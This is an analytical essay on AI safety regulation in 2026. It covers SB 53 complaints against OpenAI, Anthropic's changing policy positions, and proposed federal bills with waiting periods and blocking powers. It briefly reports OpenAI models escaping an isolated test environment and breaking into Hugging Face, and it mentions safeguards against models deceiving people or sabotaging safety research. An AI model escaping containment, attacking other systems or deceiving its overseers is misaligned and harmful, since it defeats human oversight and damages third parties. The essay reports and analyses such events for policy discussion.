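Both complaints came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The February complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had rated "High" for hacking ability. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on such models, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

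OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed this model couldn't, but it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

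The September complaint was less open to interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to place every new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for its three major releases since then, the last of which was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no category for loss of control.

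Anyone can see that a tier is missing, whereas the February dispute depended on what a phrase meant and on an ability that nobody could measure. OpenAI's more precise promise therefore left the company more exposed. A company lawyer who studied the two cases would probably advise against making another promise that precise.

SB 53's fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation, are unlikely to matter much. At its October revenue rate of $81 billion a year, Anthropic takes in that much about every six and a half minutes. A fine that small wouldn't make a company go through with an expensive pause, and it probably isn't enough to make a company weaken its framework either. Bad publicity and lawsuits put more pressure on companies. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

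Anthropic removed its pause commitment less than eight weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. SB 53 may have contributed, but Anthropic gave other reasons and had begun to reconsider its commitment long before. Anthropic also uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with such laws, so it isn't clear that California could have enforced the old promise.

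Separate documents could be useful if they let a company set ambitious goals without legal risk. They also let it keep its hardest promises out of the document the law enforces. A legislature could give companies less reason to be vague by specifying what every framework must contain, such as measurable thresholds and what the company will do when a model crosses one.

SB 53 also had little bearing on the most serious incident of its first year. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As KQED explains, the law didn't require OpenAI to report this to the state. The reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

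California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The cover page cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which are much older than any AI framework, but not SB 53.

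### The charge that safety rules protect large companies

Opponents of regulation suspect a different motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was harming start-ups.

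The charge has some economic logic, because many compliance costs are the same for a small company as for a large one. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 4 percent of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, but only about 0.02 percent at Anthropic. A large developer might therefore welcome a rule that smaller rivals could not afford.

The state laws are a poor example of this, though. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as Amodei pointed out in reply to Sacks, and its stated aims include not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. New York adopted the same revenue threshold when it amended the RAISE Act. A start-up years from training a frontier model has almost no duties under either law. Sacks's argument would be stronger if legislators lowered the threshold, or if a licensing scheme made every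 developer wait for approval. California's legislature has already noted that smaller companies' models may need further legislation.

Capture and pre-emption also predict different lobbying. A company that wants to burden its smaller rivals would lobby for demanding rules that cover them, while one that wants to avoid strict regulation would lobby for mild rules and a guarantee that nobody can add to them.

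### What Anthropic asked Congress for

Anthropic's requests changed several times in 2026. In June it urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless Congress also passed a "rigorous" federal law that dealt with catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). By October Anthropic was privately circulating a draft federal bill, which *Politico* obtained.

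Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would test the models, and developers could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

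SB 53 also uses the figures of $1 billion and 50 people, to define the disasters a company must plan for. Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could act. Adding the word "imminent" makes that limit much tighter, because METR and Anthropic both have trouble establishing whether a model is dangerous at all.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act. He thought it might even make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. He also warned that it could prevent stronger regulation when Congress seemed unusually open to it. The pre-emption model raises the same concern, but here a weak law, rather than a voluntary framework, would hold off a stronger one.

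Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language. He said it left out some things Anthropic would like in law, partly because proposals such as pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company shows what it would settle for when it circulates a bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company agreed to revise the draft.

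Amodei asked for considerably more on 30 November, in the essay that announced Anthropic's delay. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises his five principles for legislation:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
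- Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit prevents AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement.
- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei no longer wanted the government to wait until disaster was imminent before it could act, though he wanted a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with every regulation.

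### Waiting periods and the power to block

Amodei's main suggestion for the speed limit is that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the wait substantially.

Unlike a conditional pause, this wait begins whenever a company builds a significantly more capable model, even if no test has found a danger, and it normally ends on a set date, whether or not the safeguards are ready. This avoids the disputes over test results that made thresholds hard to apply, although someone would still have to decide which models count as significantly more capable.

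The wait would probably not slow progress by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland works with. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimated, with wide uncertainty, that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they don't confirm each other. Amodei had hoped that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two", and this measure alone would gain about four months.

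Amodei's fifth principle is closer to the original idea. By Lifland's account, Amodei sees promise in a rule that would stop a company from training or deploying a model past a set level of ability unless its safeguards had kept pace. This would write a conditional pause into law, and the government would judge whether the condition had been met. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because a cap doesn't depend on proving that a particular model is safe.

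By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills, which Transformer (December 2026) describes in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much else they demand:

| Bill | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
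| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would require companies to get permission before a release, which is the change in default that Siméon Campos wanted in 2023. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, a long time given that Anthropic thinks its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

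None of the bills is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

### Which prediction fits better

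Christiano and METR were right about the form the law would take. Before 2023 no developer had published a framework of this kind, and by 2026 three American states and the EU had built rules around such frameworks. California's legislature referred directly to the companies' existing practice. Anthropic also says the principles behind its policy helped inform these laws, though the EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any framework existed.

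METR expected outsiders to demand higher standards, and this has happened mainly in proposals. The enacted American laws require large developers to do roughly what the more careful ones already did, with added reporting and, in Illinois, an audit. They include no general power to stop a dangerous model.

Laws have passed despite the voluntary frameworks, contrary to the strict pre-emption model, which predicts that companies will restrain themselves enough to prevent any legislation. A milder version fits better, in which the frameworks gave legislators something to settle for when a stronger bill met resistance. The companies' lobbying is consistent with this. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic asked California to drop most of the enforcement that would have come before any harm occurred, and later judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Resistance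 to SB 53 was weaker. Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI said, according to The Decoder, that it had not opposed the bill and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards.

There is less evidence that the frameworks caused the stronger bans to fail. Neither Newsom nor Hochul gave companies' voluntary promises as their main objection, although their stated reasons may not be their real ones. SB 1047 also relied on written safety plans much like the frameworks, so the same idea helped shape both the strict bill that failed and the mild one that passed. Without the frameworks, California might have passed a ban or nothing at all.

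Changes in Anthropic's behaviour also fit the pre-emption model. Under this model, the greater the threat of regulation, the more companies will promise. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it cited an anti-regulatory political climate. By the end of November, with Democrats about to take over Congress, it had accepted embedded evaluators, adopted a waiting period and delayed a model.

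A sincere company could have behaved the same way. If pausing alone would harm it too much, it has less reason to bind itself when no law will bind its rivals. Its models also became much more capable between February and November, which is a good reason for more caution. The October draft is harder to explain as caution, because its narrow blocking power and its limits on state law would have restricted what governments could do. Amodei's November principles lean toward letting governments do more. Congress will learn more from the text Anthropic supports next and from what it is willing to give up to get that text passed.

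Events may have mattered more than either mechanism. Amodei and the sponsors of the three bills called for powers to block models in a year when AI agents had attacked another company, and Parthasarathy thought midterm voters had shown they were unhappy about AI. In the economic model, both the attack and the voters' discontent would make it easier to campaign for strict law. Years of voluntary frameworks had already given legislators definitions, tests and people experienced in using them, but had not produced a law in the United States that could block a model.
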